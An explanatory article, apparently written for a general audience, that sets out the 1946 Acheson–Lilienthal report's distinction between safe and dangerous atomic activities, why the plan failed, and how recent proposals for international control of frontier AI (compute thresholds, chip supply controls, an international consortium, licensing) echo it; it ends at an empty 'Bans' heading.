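# The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal line between safe and dangerous atomic activities, applied to frontier AI

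## What did the 1946 report call safe and dangerous, and why?

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report is a United States government document of March 1946 on how to prevent the use of atomic energy in war without giving up its peaceful uses. It proposed that an international body own and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, and that nations, companies and universities carry on the rest under light supervision. Governments never set up such a body, but people who write about artificial intelligence have returned to the idea, mostly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train a model by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference is running the finished model, which anyone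 with a copy of the weights can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training while people keep the safe AI applications they already have. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports a suggestion that international rules start at roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives one reason to compare AI with atomic energy, which is that nuclear explosives and AI both need finite physical inputs and a defined technological process. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives another, that the 1940s are a rare case of great powers seriously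 discussing how to avoid an arms race in a new technology.

### The authors and their starting point

On 7 January 1946, Secretary of State James F. Byrnes set up a committee on atomic energy ahead of talks in a new United Nations commission on the subject. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired it. The other members were John McCloy and three leaders of the wartime bomb effort, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and General Leslie Groves. On 23 January the committee gave the detailed work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that ran dams and power stations. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three men from industry: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. *The Race to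 Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, names Oppenheimer as the report's primary author.

The consultants worked almost full time for seven weeks and visited Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they had at first expected only to list the options with their strengths and weaknesses. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. The State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for discussion, without committing to it as policy.

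The Acheson–Lilienthal report concluded that a plan for international control was possible because uranium is the only substance found in nature in any abundance that can sustain a chain reaction. Atomic bombs and atomic power plants both depend on this reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus and releases more neutrons that split further nuclei. There were two ways to make an explosive from uranium. Plants like those at Oak Ridge separated out uranium-235, a rare isotope (isotopes of an element share its chemistry but differ in weight). Reactors like those at Hanford, Washington, then known as piles, turned ordinary uranium into plutonium. Thorium could also yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process.

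Atomic energy depended on uranium, so a system of control could focus on that material. The consultants wrote that protection against misuse would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They wanted arrangements that would stay valid for a decade or two, and did not claim that uranium would remain essential forever. They expected that adding a new material to a working system would be much easier than starting the system.

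### Why inspectors would not be enough

The consultants started with the same idea as most people in 1946, a treaty under which nations would renounce the bomb and international inspectors would check that they complied. They came to think this was hopeless because peaceful atomic work and bomb development follow the same path for much of the way. A nation with a lawful programme would therefore already have done most of the work needed for a bomb.

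*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* used the example of a reactor that makes plutonium, which can go into a power station or a bomb. If a treaty permitted the first use and forbade the second, an inspector in the plant would find the same equipment and the same product in either case, and would have to work out what the owners meant to do with the plutonium. The report concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion to bombs, and that the prohibition would itself encourage nations to evade it.

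Inspection also had practical problems. By one estimate, guarding a single diffusion plant (a type of uranium separation plant) against diversion would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check people of every rank as well as accounts and instruments, and know where scientists, and probably students, worked. Companies would worry about their industrial secrets, and the consultants thought Americans would find all this as obnoxious as anyone. It was unclear who would take a job that consisted of looking for evidence of bad faith. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An organisation that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

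The consultants could imagine easing some of these problems, but they saw no way to ease the rivalry between nations as long as each nation ran its own dangerous plants. Even a government that signed the treaty in good faith has a reason to start a secret programme if it suspects its neighbour of cheating, and the neighbour can reason the same way. Uranium made the rivalry worse, because rich deposits lay in relatively few places and every ambitious state wanted a share.

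The report's remedy was to reserve dangerous activities for an international agency. If only the agency may mine uranium, a mine that anyone else opens is a violation from the first day, and other nations need not wait to learn where the ore is going. The report described such a mine as a "red light". The same held for plutonium reactors and separation plants, which would be illegal outside the agency whatever the owner's stated purpose. The plan kept inspection, which the report called vital, but made it much simpler, because finding a prohibited operation is easier than detecting unlawful conduct within a lawful one.

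The consultants acknowledged that a determined government might hide a particular site by camouflage or careful choice of location. But they thought the whole undertaking, from the mine to the finished bomb, was too vast and too peculiar to conceal. Their argument therefore depends on bomb-making remaining a large-scale undertaking.

### Why a total monopoly would fail too

The simplest way to end national ownership of dangerous plants would have been to give the international agency all atomic activities. But Oppenheimer (1946) argued in *Atomic Explosives* that a ban on national activities strict enough to inspire confidence would also shut out nations that wanted the field's benefits. Some people in 1946 went further and suggested outlawing atomic research altogether. The consultants answered that attempts to suppress inquiry had always failed, and that medicine, biology and physics stood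 to gain a great deal from radioactive materials.

The consultants rejected a complete international monopoly for political reasons and because the agency's competence might suffer. They thought a monopoly would disrupt industrial practice in the United States and elsewhere, and that people would come to resent its restrictions and stop supporting its security purposes. It would also bring back, in a milder form, the suspicion and deceit that had led them to reject inspection. An agency with no outside colleagues or competitors might become inbred and bureaucratic. The consultants wanted its experts to have regular contact with scientists in universities and companies, which required serious atomic work outside the agency.

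The plan thus needed a dividing line, and it needed one that left something worthwhile on the free side.

### The test

The Acheson–Lilienthal report called an activity dangerous if it offered a solution to any one of the three problems a country must solve to make an atomic bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. An activity also counted as dangerous if it would offer such a solution after "subtle alterations" to the installation.

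An activity did not have to solve all three problems to count as dangerous. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classes uranium mining as dangerous even though ore is useless to a bomb-maker without further plants, and a weapons workshop as dangerous even if someone else controls the fissionable material. This was deliberate, because the consultants held that no single point of control was reliable enough on its own and wanted some control at every stage and on every path.

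The report called an activity safe if, with minimal supervision, it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", regardless of what its operators chose to do. A laboratory's excellent reputation therefore had no bearing on whether its work was classed as safe. Even a hostile government could run a safe installation without alarming its neighbours, because the installation could not help it towards a bomb.

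Few installations that contain plutonium or uranium-235 are harmless in that absolute sense, so the consultants needed a working criterion. They considered how much material there was, compared with the amount needed for a weapon, and whether it had been denatured, which means mixed with another isotope so that it still works as fuel but is hard to use in a bomb. Twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, explained denaturing in a Department of State press release (1946). The added isotope has the same chemistry as the explosive one, so ordinary chemical processing cannot separate them. A country that wanted to do so would need a smaller version of the Oak Ridge separation plant, and would probably spend one to three years building it and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs.

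Together the two properties give four cases:

| | Denatured | Not denatured |
|---|---|---|
| **Too little for a bomb** | Safe | Safe with some supervision |
| **Large amount** | Safe with some supervision | Dangerous |

The report classed as dangerous any installation that made large quantities of material suitable for weapons, whatever fuel it ran on. Otherwise, a government could run a reactor on harmless fuel and collect the plutonium it produced.

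Quantity is a fairly firm criterion, because a bomb needs at least a certain amount of material. Denaturing was the weaker part of the scheme. The consultants conceded that better explosive designs might one day make denatured material usable, and the twelve scientists warned against relying on denaturing alone. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it does not work as people believed at the time.

### Three safe activities and four dangerous ones

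The clearest example of a safe activity was the use of radioactive materials as tracers, which researchers follow through a living body or an industrial process by detecting their radiation. The consultants saw no reason to limit this work on safety grounds.

The report's next safe activity was running small research reactors on denatured fuel. At low power such a reactor could not make a militarily significant amount of plutonium, but it could supply neutrons for experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. It could also make radioactive materials too short-lived to ship from a distant plant. The consultants considered whether a government might build many small reactors and pool their contents. They thought that even a dozen or more in one country would pose no real danger, because the fuel was denatured and scarce.

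The third safe activity was power generation in large reactors on denatured fuel, which they called "more marginal".

The Acheson–Lilienthal report classed four activities as dangerous. The first was supplying the raw material, which meant prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium. The second and third, which produce fissionable material, were enriching uranium-235 by any method then known and operating reactors that make plutonium, together with the plants that extract it. The fourth was research and development on atomic explosives. All other research could stay in national and private hands, and the consultants expected it to offer outsiders the greatest opportunities.

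### The power reactor

The large power reactor is the most instructive item on either list because it fails half of the criterion. The consultants had in mind plants of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, which would hold a good deal of fissionable material. They judged these plants safe because of the fuel, the design and the time any misuse would take.

The reactor would use denatured fuel and have no uranium or thorium anywhere else, because neutrons striking either would breed new explosive material. Builders would use something like iron or lead for the structure and make those parts impossible to remove. Such a reactor only consumes its fuel, so supervision could focus on making sure nobody replaced the inert parts.

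A government that decided to use the fuel for bombs anyway would have to shut the reactor down, remove intensely radioactive waste from the fuel, separate the fuel from its denaturant and set up a plant for making weapons. The consultants estimated that it would take about two or three years to get a small number of bombs from one reactor's material. The shutdown would be conspicuous, and other nations would have the rest of that time to respond. "Safe" here means that making bombs would be slow and visible, which is a much weaker claim than that it would be physically impossible. The estimate also depends heavily on the denaturing step.

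Only the dangerous plants could make fuel for the safe reactors. Making plutonium gives off large amounts of heat, which a suitably designed plant could turn into electricity. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so if atomic power grew into a large industry, roughly half of it would be an international monopoly and the rest would be open to nations and companies. No safe power reactor could start for several years, because the dangerous plants first had to build up a stock of fuel. The consultants welcomed the delay because it would give engineers time to study how to supervise the safe reactors.

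The 1946 report states openly that the safe operations were possible only because someone was carrying on the dangerous ones. No one can therefore design an entire atomic energy programme so that its operators' intentions do not matter. Licensed reactors could meet that standard, but the plants that supplied them could not. For those plants, the world would have to trust the international staff or ensure that seizing a plant brought little advantage.

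### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed assigning the dangerous activities to a new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the separation plants and the plutonium reactors. It would have to control raw materials first, because the rest of the plan depended on that.

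Ownership would also let the Authority oversee the safe activities. It would lease denatured fuel to nations rather than sell it, and the lease would include a right of access. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design for approval and advice, then receive a licence and the fuel. The Authority would occasionally send scientists to do research and look around. Power reactors were less safe, so engineers would visit them frequently, and their main task might well be to help the operators. The consultants thought that visitors who were useful to their hosts would learn more than a police force could. For suspicious sites outside these arrangements, they suggested that the Authority could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to grant access.

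The Authority was to do its own research, including research on atomic explosives. The consultants reasoned that weapons design was in its infancy, that ignorance about what was possible was itself a danger, and that this research could hardly be left to competing nations. They also thought that an agency that only policed would soon fail to recognise new routes to a weapon, and that interesting technical work would attract scientists who would never sign up as inspectors.

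*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also planned for the Authority's collapse. In early 1946 all the major plants were in the United States, and other countries had only American good intentions to rely on. The Authority would spread its mines, plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. It could not defend a plant against the country around it, and any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. Instead, if one nation seized the facilities on its soil, the others would be protected by having similar facilities on theirs. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the seizing nation would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. To lengthen that interval, the Authority would keep stockpiles small and, where practicable, denatured or too dilute for a bomb.

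This balance would have taken years to build, and until then the arrangement favoured the United States. The plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset, and if the plan failed during the transition, the existing plants would still be on American soil. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that this advantage would disappear once the Authority was in full operation.

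The Authority's last duty was to keep revising the line between safe and dangerous activities. The consultants wrote that the line "will not stay fixed" and that an agency unable to re-examine it would not deserve confidence. They expected it to shift in both directions. New explosive designs could make denatured fuel dangerous, and some material other than uranium or thorium might turn out to be usable. The separation plants at Oak Ridge were hard to hide because they were enormous and consumed huge amounts of power, but the consultants noted that no law of nature required such plants to be so large or use so much power.

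The consultants were less sure how the re-examination would work. The Authority's charter could name the activities that were plainly dangerous and those that were plainly safe, but for the middle of the range they could say only that "administrative machinery" was needed. They did not settle which changes the Authority could make by itself and which would have to go to the Security Council or to individual nations. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also asks how the Authority could withdraw an activity from national hands once new discoveries had shown it to be dangerous, since governments and companies might by then have years of investment in it. The consultants called such difficulties manageable and left the answer to whoever would write the charter.

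## Why did the plan fail, and what did Zaidi and Dafoe learn from it?

Governments never adopted the plan, so they never tested in practice whether the line between safe and dangerous activities would hold. Nuclear researchers later answered much of that question. The line had a serious flaw, but the United States and the Soviet Union mostly disagreed about other issues, and they would probably have failed to reach agreement even without that flaw.

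### The warning of April 1946

Attention turned to denaturing as soon as the report appeared, and a writer in Time magazine called it the report's "heart & soul". The technical facts were secret, so outsiders could only guess how it worked. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that General Groves and some scientists criticised the report for relying on an impractical idea. Groves then called together the twelve Manhattan Project scientists whose statement the State Department released on 9 April. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Thomas, had been among the report's five consultants.

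In the State Department press release, the scientists still expected denaturing to "play a helpful part". They estimated that a country without a separation plant would need one to three years to undo it, but that a country with a plant ready would be only months from significant bomb production. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, they thought it unwise to count on even one year. They added that for some explosives, which they did not name, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but still possible.

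### What became of denaturing

Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing is not technically possible and that the planners could plausibly have foreseen this. The first claim is right about plutonium but too broad about uranium.

To denature uranium, an operator dilutes the explosive isotope, uranium-235, with the common one, uranium-238. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) equates the result with low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel in today's power stations. The process also works on uranium from dismantled weapons. *Strategies for denaturing the weapons-grade plutonium stockpile*, a paper from the company that ran the Savannah River weapons plant, notes that operators can dilute highly enriched uranium into fuel for commercial reactors. Nobody can make a bomb from such fuel without enriching it again, so denaturing still works for uranium.

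It survives with the condition that the twelve scientists attached to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 as a much weaker successor to the proposed Authority, inspects civilian nuclear material. Olli Heinonen, who once ran those inspections, calls undeclared plants the IAEA's Achilles heel in his foreword to Jones's *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (2018). He writes that the world relied heavily on intelligence from governments in the case of Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. Diluted uranium has another weakness. The fresh fuel is useless for a bomb, but a reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium.

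The denaturant for plutonium was to be other plutonium isotopes, mainly plutonium-240, which build up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons by itself, and these can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. According to Nuclear Policy 101, the scientists who advised the consultants already knew of bomb designs that might overcome this problem, and American tests in the late 1940s proved that such designs worked.

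The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) states that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a weapon, though some are less convenient than others. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* reaches the same conclusion. In 1962 the United States exploded a device in Nevada to learn whether reactor-grade plutonium would work. Jones (2013) reports that the plutonium came from Britain and that the yield was below 20 kilotons. Some in the nuclear industry deny that the material was reactor-grade, but Jones disagrees with them. Jones also calculates that a design from the early 1950s would yield about 5 kilotons with such plutonium and have a lethal area about 40 per cent of that of a 20-kiloton bomb.

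The physicist Alexander DeVolpi disagrees, and holds that heavily irradiated reactor-grade plutonium is for practical purposes unsuitable for military-quality weapons. Jones partly agrees, conceding that any country with a choice would take weapon-grade plutonium. But a country with a civilian plutonium programme may have only reactor-grade plutonium. Under the 1946 test, nothing that allows even a poor bomb counts as safe. IAEA inspectors do not distinguish between grades of plutonium.

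On this evidence, large reactors running on denatured plutonium belong on the dangerous side, although the consultants had called them safe with some supervision. Radioactive tracers still belong on the safe side, as do small research reactors, which contain too little material to matter much. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than the consultants expected, and Summerscales writes that controlling the mines was no longer workable either.

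Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the denaturing episode that international control is easier when people can separate the dangerous uses of a technology from the productive ones "cleanly, verifiably, and robustly". The consultants wanted such a separation and relied on a speculative technique to get it.

### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's answer

In March 1946 President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch had authority to shape policy and refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The plan he presented on 14 June kept the report's Atomic Development Authority but changed its role and added penalties.

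According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch moved the line by leaving uranium mining and refining to private industry. Summerscales, however, writes that the plan called for international ownership of all nuclear materials, including ore, and Andrew Brown, in a chapter from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists uranium mining among the activities the Authority would control. These accounts may be compatible if Baruch meant for companies to mine ore that the Authority controlled. But if private mines were legal, opening one would no longer be the "red light" the consultants wanted.

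The penalties caused more trouble. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted no country to be able to veto it. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally block a decision, and the Soviet Union, usually outvoted there, depended on this right. Baruch made removing the veto his main issue. Critics, among them Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse either way. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with the critics and add that Baruch had stressed the veto so heavily to the American public that he had little room to compromise.

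Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that banned the bomb itself instead of drawing a line between safe and dangerous activities. States would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance. Historians believe that the Soviet Union made the offer for propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept it. The United States could not accept it because it would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building theirs.

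Whatever the motives, the order of steps was a real difficulty, because only one side had bombs and any sequence left somebody exposed. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and ended with the surrender of American weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint to Truman. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and would have to show both at the start. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the transition.

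In December 1946 the American proposal won ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, since the plan was worthless without Soviet participation. That same month, Soviet scientists achieved their first chain reaction in an experimental reactor. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but the Council then had only eleven members. The total of twelve matches the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the Council's members and Canada.

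### Why Zaidi and Dafoe think failure was overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have saved the plan. They think better diplomacy would probably not have changed the outcome.

Zaidi and Dafoe explain the failure mainly through a trade-off between transparency and security, an idea they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An agreement to limit weapons needs enough monitoring to show each side that the other has no secret programme, but that monitoring also makes the monitored country more vulnerable. In 1946, inspectors who mapped Soviet mines and laboratories would also have supplied a list of targets, at a time when American generals and commentators were openly discussing a preventive attack. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil in any case. Zaidi and Dafoe find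 it hard to imagine an inspection scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without appearing to Moscow to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

Even with the consultants' ban on dangerous plants outside the Authority, inspectors would have needed access to a great deal of territory to be confident that there was no hidden plant.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted the agreement very much. Many American officials counted on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army and expected to keep a monopoly for years. Groves usually estimated that the Soviets were twenty years from having a bomb. Some scientists expected one within a few years, but secrecy rules kept some of them from arguing their case. The Soviet test of August 1949 showed that their estimate was closer. Stalin had committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years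 later that Stalin would never have given it up. Quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and news in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, destroyed what trust remained between the two governments.

Others put more weight on the terms of the offer. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the research institute RAND conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance, according to a summary in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. Oppenheimer also thought that Soviet refusal only partly explained the failure. Summerscales reports that he called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and faulted Washington for not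 approaching Soviet leaders directly.

The disagreement matters for anyone who wants to try again with another technology, because a fairer offer might succeed if the terms were at fault, but fairness would not have been enough if Stalin would have built the bomb regardless. The evidence about Stalin favours Zaidi and Dafoe, though they admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. They suggest that the outcome might have changed if, among other things, Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been militarily equal. Military equality is close to what Boudreaux and colleagues have in mind.

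### From the 1940s to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the episode. A spectacular new technology and a sense of crisis turned a proposal that would normally have seemed naive into official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. Even officials who cared mainly about national power briefly supported it, though their support was shallow, and some offered it to please the public or to put the blame on Moscow.

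They are careful about how far this carries. It is a single case, and one large shock might have produced a different result, so they advise readers to learn from how people reasoned and reacted along the way and not mainly from the outcome. They also list ways in which AI differs from atomic energy in the 1940s, of which these bear most on international control:

| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | AI in 2021 |
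|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | States controlled and funded it | Mostly private companies |
| **Economic value** | Unclear, with few sites in use | Already large and spread across the world |
| **Secrecy** | Closely guarded | More public and international |
| **Verification** | Tests and missiles visible from outside; supply chain easier to control | Harder to check without disrupting industry |
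| **Strategic value** | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious point at which more stops helping |

Private companies still lead the field, and the economic value of AI has grown, so a ban or monopoly would now cost more than in 2021. AI development has also become more secretive, closer to the nuclear pattern. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker (2023) thinks the difficulties of verification could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed, provided that governments concentrate on computer chips and prepare the methods in time. This is a forecast, since nobody has yet built such a system. As for strategic value, Boudreaux and colleagues think the major powers still lack a shared idea of what stability in AI would mean.

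One of the paper's more hopeful contrasts with the 1940s has weakened. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe described great-power relations as much less zero-sum than those between the United States and the Soviet Union after the war. By 2025 Hatz was describing an intense competition for leadership in AI, reminiscent of the nuclear arms race.

Zaidi and Dafoe explain why a line between safe and dangerous AI would help and how the atomic line went wrong, but they leave it to others to propose one for AI.

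### Is the comparison any use?

Many writers think AI is too different from nuclear technology for nuclear history to guide AI policy. Hatz collects their objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

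Hatz accepts these differences but argues that critics misjudge the comparison's purpose. In a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, she found that many do not depend on a close similarity between the two. Some borrow concepts, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues do, for example, when they adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for dominance because rivals could sabotage their computing facilities. Others use the past as a warning, sometimes by drawing a lesson from a difference, such as showing that a method of nuclear inspection would not work on software. The Acheson–Lilienthal report has also made it respectable to discuss very ambitious schemes.

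This is a good answer to the charge that the comparison is useless, but it does not show that any particular scheme would work. The 1946 plan can lead people to consider international ownership even if it isn't feasible. Hatz's choice of works also favours her conclusion. She left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, which probably excluded some of the analogy's sharpest critics.

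Hatz does not ask whether the particular line between safe and dangerous activities could carry over to AI. Carrying it over would require a closer similarity than borrowing a concept does, because the 1946 line depended on control of uranium. In the works she reviews, the closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced computer chip. Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue for controlling chips but concede two weaknesses in the parallel: chips emit no radiation that a detector could find, and nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to releasing a trained model's weights.

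## Who proposes international control of only the most powerful AI?

Since 2023, several authors have proposed where to draw the line between safe and dangerous AI, a question Zaidi and Dafoe left to others. Most draw it at an amount of training compute and would leave AI below it largely alone. They disagree about what should happen above it. Some want an international body to do the dangerous work itself, as the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed for uranium and plutonium. Others would let states and companies do it under licence or inspection, or would ban it.

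### An international owner

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes the proposal closest to the 1946 plan, which it calls an international monopoly. One international body would hold the resources needed to develop the most powerful AI, under rules agreed between states, and every nation that followed the rules would share the benefits. The paper cites the Acheson–Lilienthal report as the model, including its argument against relying on inspection. It focuses on "transformative AI", meaning AI that could rapidly and irreversibly change a whole area of economic or social life, but does not give a FLOP threshold for it.

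A monopoly needs an input it can control. In 1946 this was uranium and thorium, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest advanced chips for AI. Software and data are easy to copy, share and steal, but only a few firms make the chips, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The international body would control this supply chain and track where the chips went. It might also keep its training methods secret.

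If large developers keep gaining an advantage from their size, the body might need fewer of these controls. The United States and the European Union, for example, could pool their resources and build a lead that no rival would hope to close. But the authors concede that if even modest AI helped people make biological weapons, a lead would not be enough and some form of global verification would be necessary.

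Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring than verifiable limits, under which states and firms keep developing AI within agreed caps. Both arrangements might require chip tracking. With caps, however, states and firms would still own large computing centres, so inspectors would also have to find out what each centre was running and whether the rules allowed it. A monopoly would remove that task because nobody else would have such a centre. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the 1946 consultants also wanted to avoid endless disputes over which uses were acceptable.

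This argument is sound for declared sites, but it does little to help find hidden ones. International control is also harder to establish for AI than it was for atomic energy, because all the major atomic plants were in the United States in early 1946, while companies in many countries already own AI chips. The paper does not explain how an international body would acquire those chips.

Much of the work, including writing code and analysing data, could stay decentralised. The monopoly would only have to ensure that nobody could create transformative AI without it. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the monopoly to the national computing pools that some governments plan for their researchers, except that outsiders could not own comparable facilities.

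### Objections to an owner

Emery-Xu and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. The original plan failed, and they are far from certain that an updated version could succeed. States would have to give up some sovereignty and would worry that a rival could cheat. The international body might seize power, or a group of states might capture it and exclude the rest from its benefits. Countries of the Global South would have particular reason to hesitate. They reply that a scientific agency might lack the physical means to dominate anyone. This is not very reassuring if AI could give its creator a decisive strategic advantage, as they also think it could.

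Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to require digital keys held by several major powers for a training run, so that each would have to consent before it started. They think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own. The second is to put the body's computers somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could stop the work by threatening a conventional strike. The 1946 consultants chose nearly the opposite arrangement, spreading plants among nations so that no single seizure would be decisive, though Emery-Xu and colleagues do not draw this contrast. A strike would come too late if someone had already copied the weights.

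The paper takes no position on which form of governance would work best. It rates a version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the most feasible because it has the strongest precedent. Under this arrangement, a few powers would keep the technology, agree on how to use it and compensate everyone else. This would not be enough if those powers kept taking risks to get ahead of one another. Verifiable limits would address that problem, but the paper finds no clear case of major powers accepting limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. It excludes the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 because nuclear weapons already served the same purpose better than biological ones.

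### An earlier version

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, had already proposed a more specific monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or outperform people at most valuable work. The paper does not cite the 1946 report, but its design is similar. Only a single facility would be allowed to train models above a compute threshold, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would order cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of training runs, to block anything larger. Member states would later add a directory of chips and export controls. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

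The consortium would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that it could prove safe. It would move on to stronger models slowly, and only after succeeding at this level. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific results, perhaps in medicine, which all members would share.

The consortium's staff would work in separate compartments under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for disclosing protected information. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with member states, because a technique for getting more out of a small, safer model could also make the largest models far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralising safety research could slow it down, much as the 1946 consultants feared that their agency would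 become inbred. They offer a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this.

### Licences and inspections

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts from rules governments had already begun to write. National regulators would give extra scrutiny to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. At first, a company would only have to notify the government of such a run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval before starting. It would also have to protect its weights from theft, report how it used its data centres and let outsiders test a model before release.

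Three international institutions would build on these national rules. One, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, would monitor whether countries met common standards. Another, a Secure Chips Agreement, would stop countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. Belfield argues that such controls could work because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item on the list of controlled nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

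The remaining institution is a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, which could carry out frontier training itself. This comes close to ownership, but by an alliance rather than a world body. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right that Moscow rejected Baruch's plan because it seemed designed to cement American dominance, Beijing could easily see this project the same way.

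AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of recommendations from 2026, would leave development with companies but slow them all down. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race recklessly to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way), and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, then several in different countries advance slowly together while states enforce the safeguards. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which seems to mean that each side could destroy the other's computing centres.

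Plan A works more like a speed limit than a boundary between safe and dangerous activities. Emery-Xu and colleagues had objected that caps can keep many competitors close to a breakthrough, which increases the chance that one of them will cheat or drop its safety precautions. That objection applies strongly to Plan A, but AI Futures fears the alternative more, a world in which a tiny group, or even one person, controls the only superintelligent systems.

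### Bans

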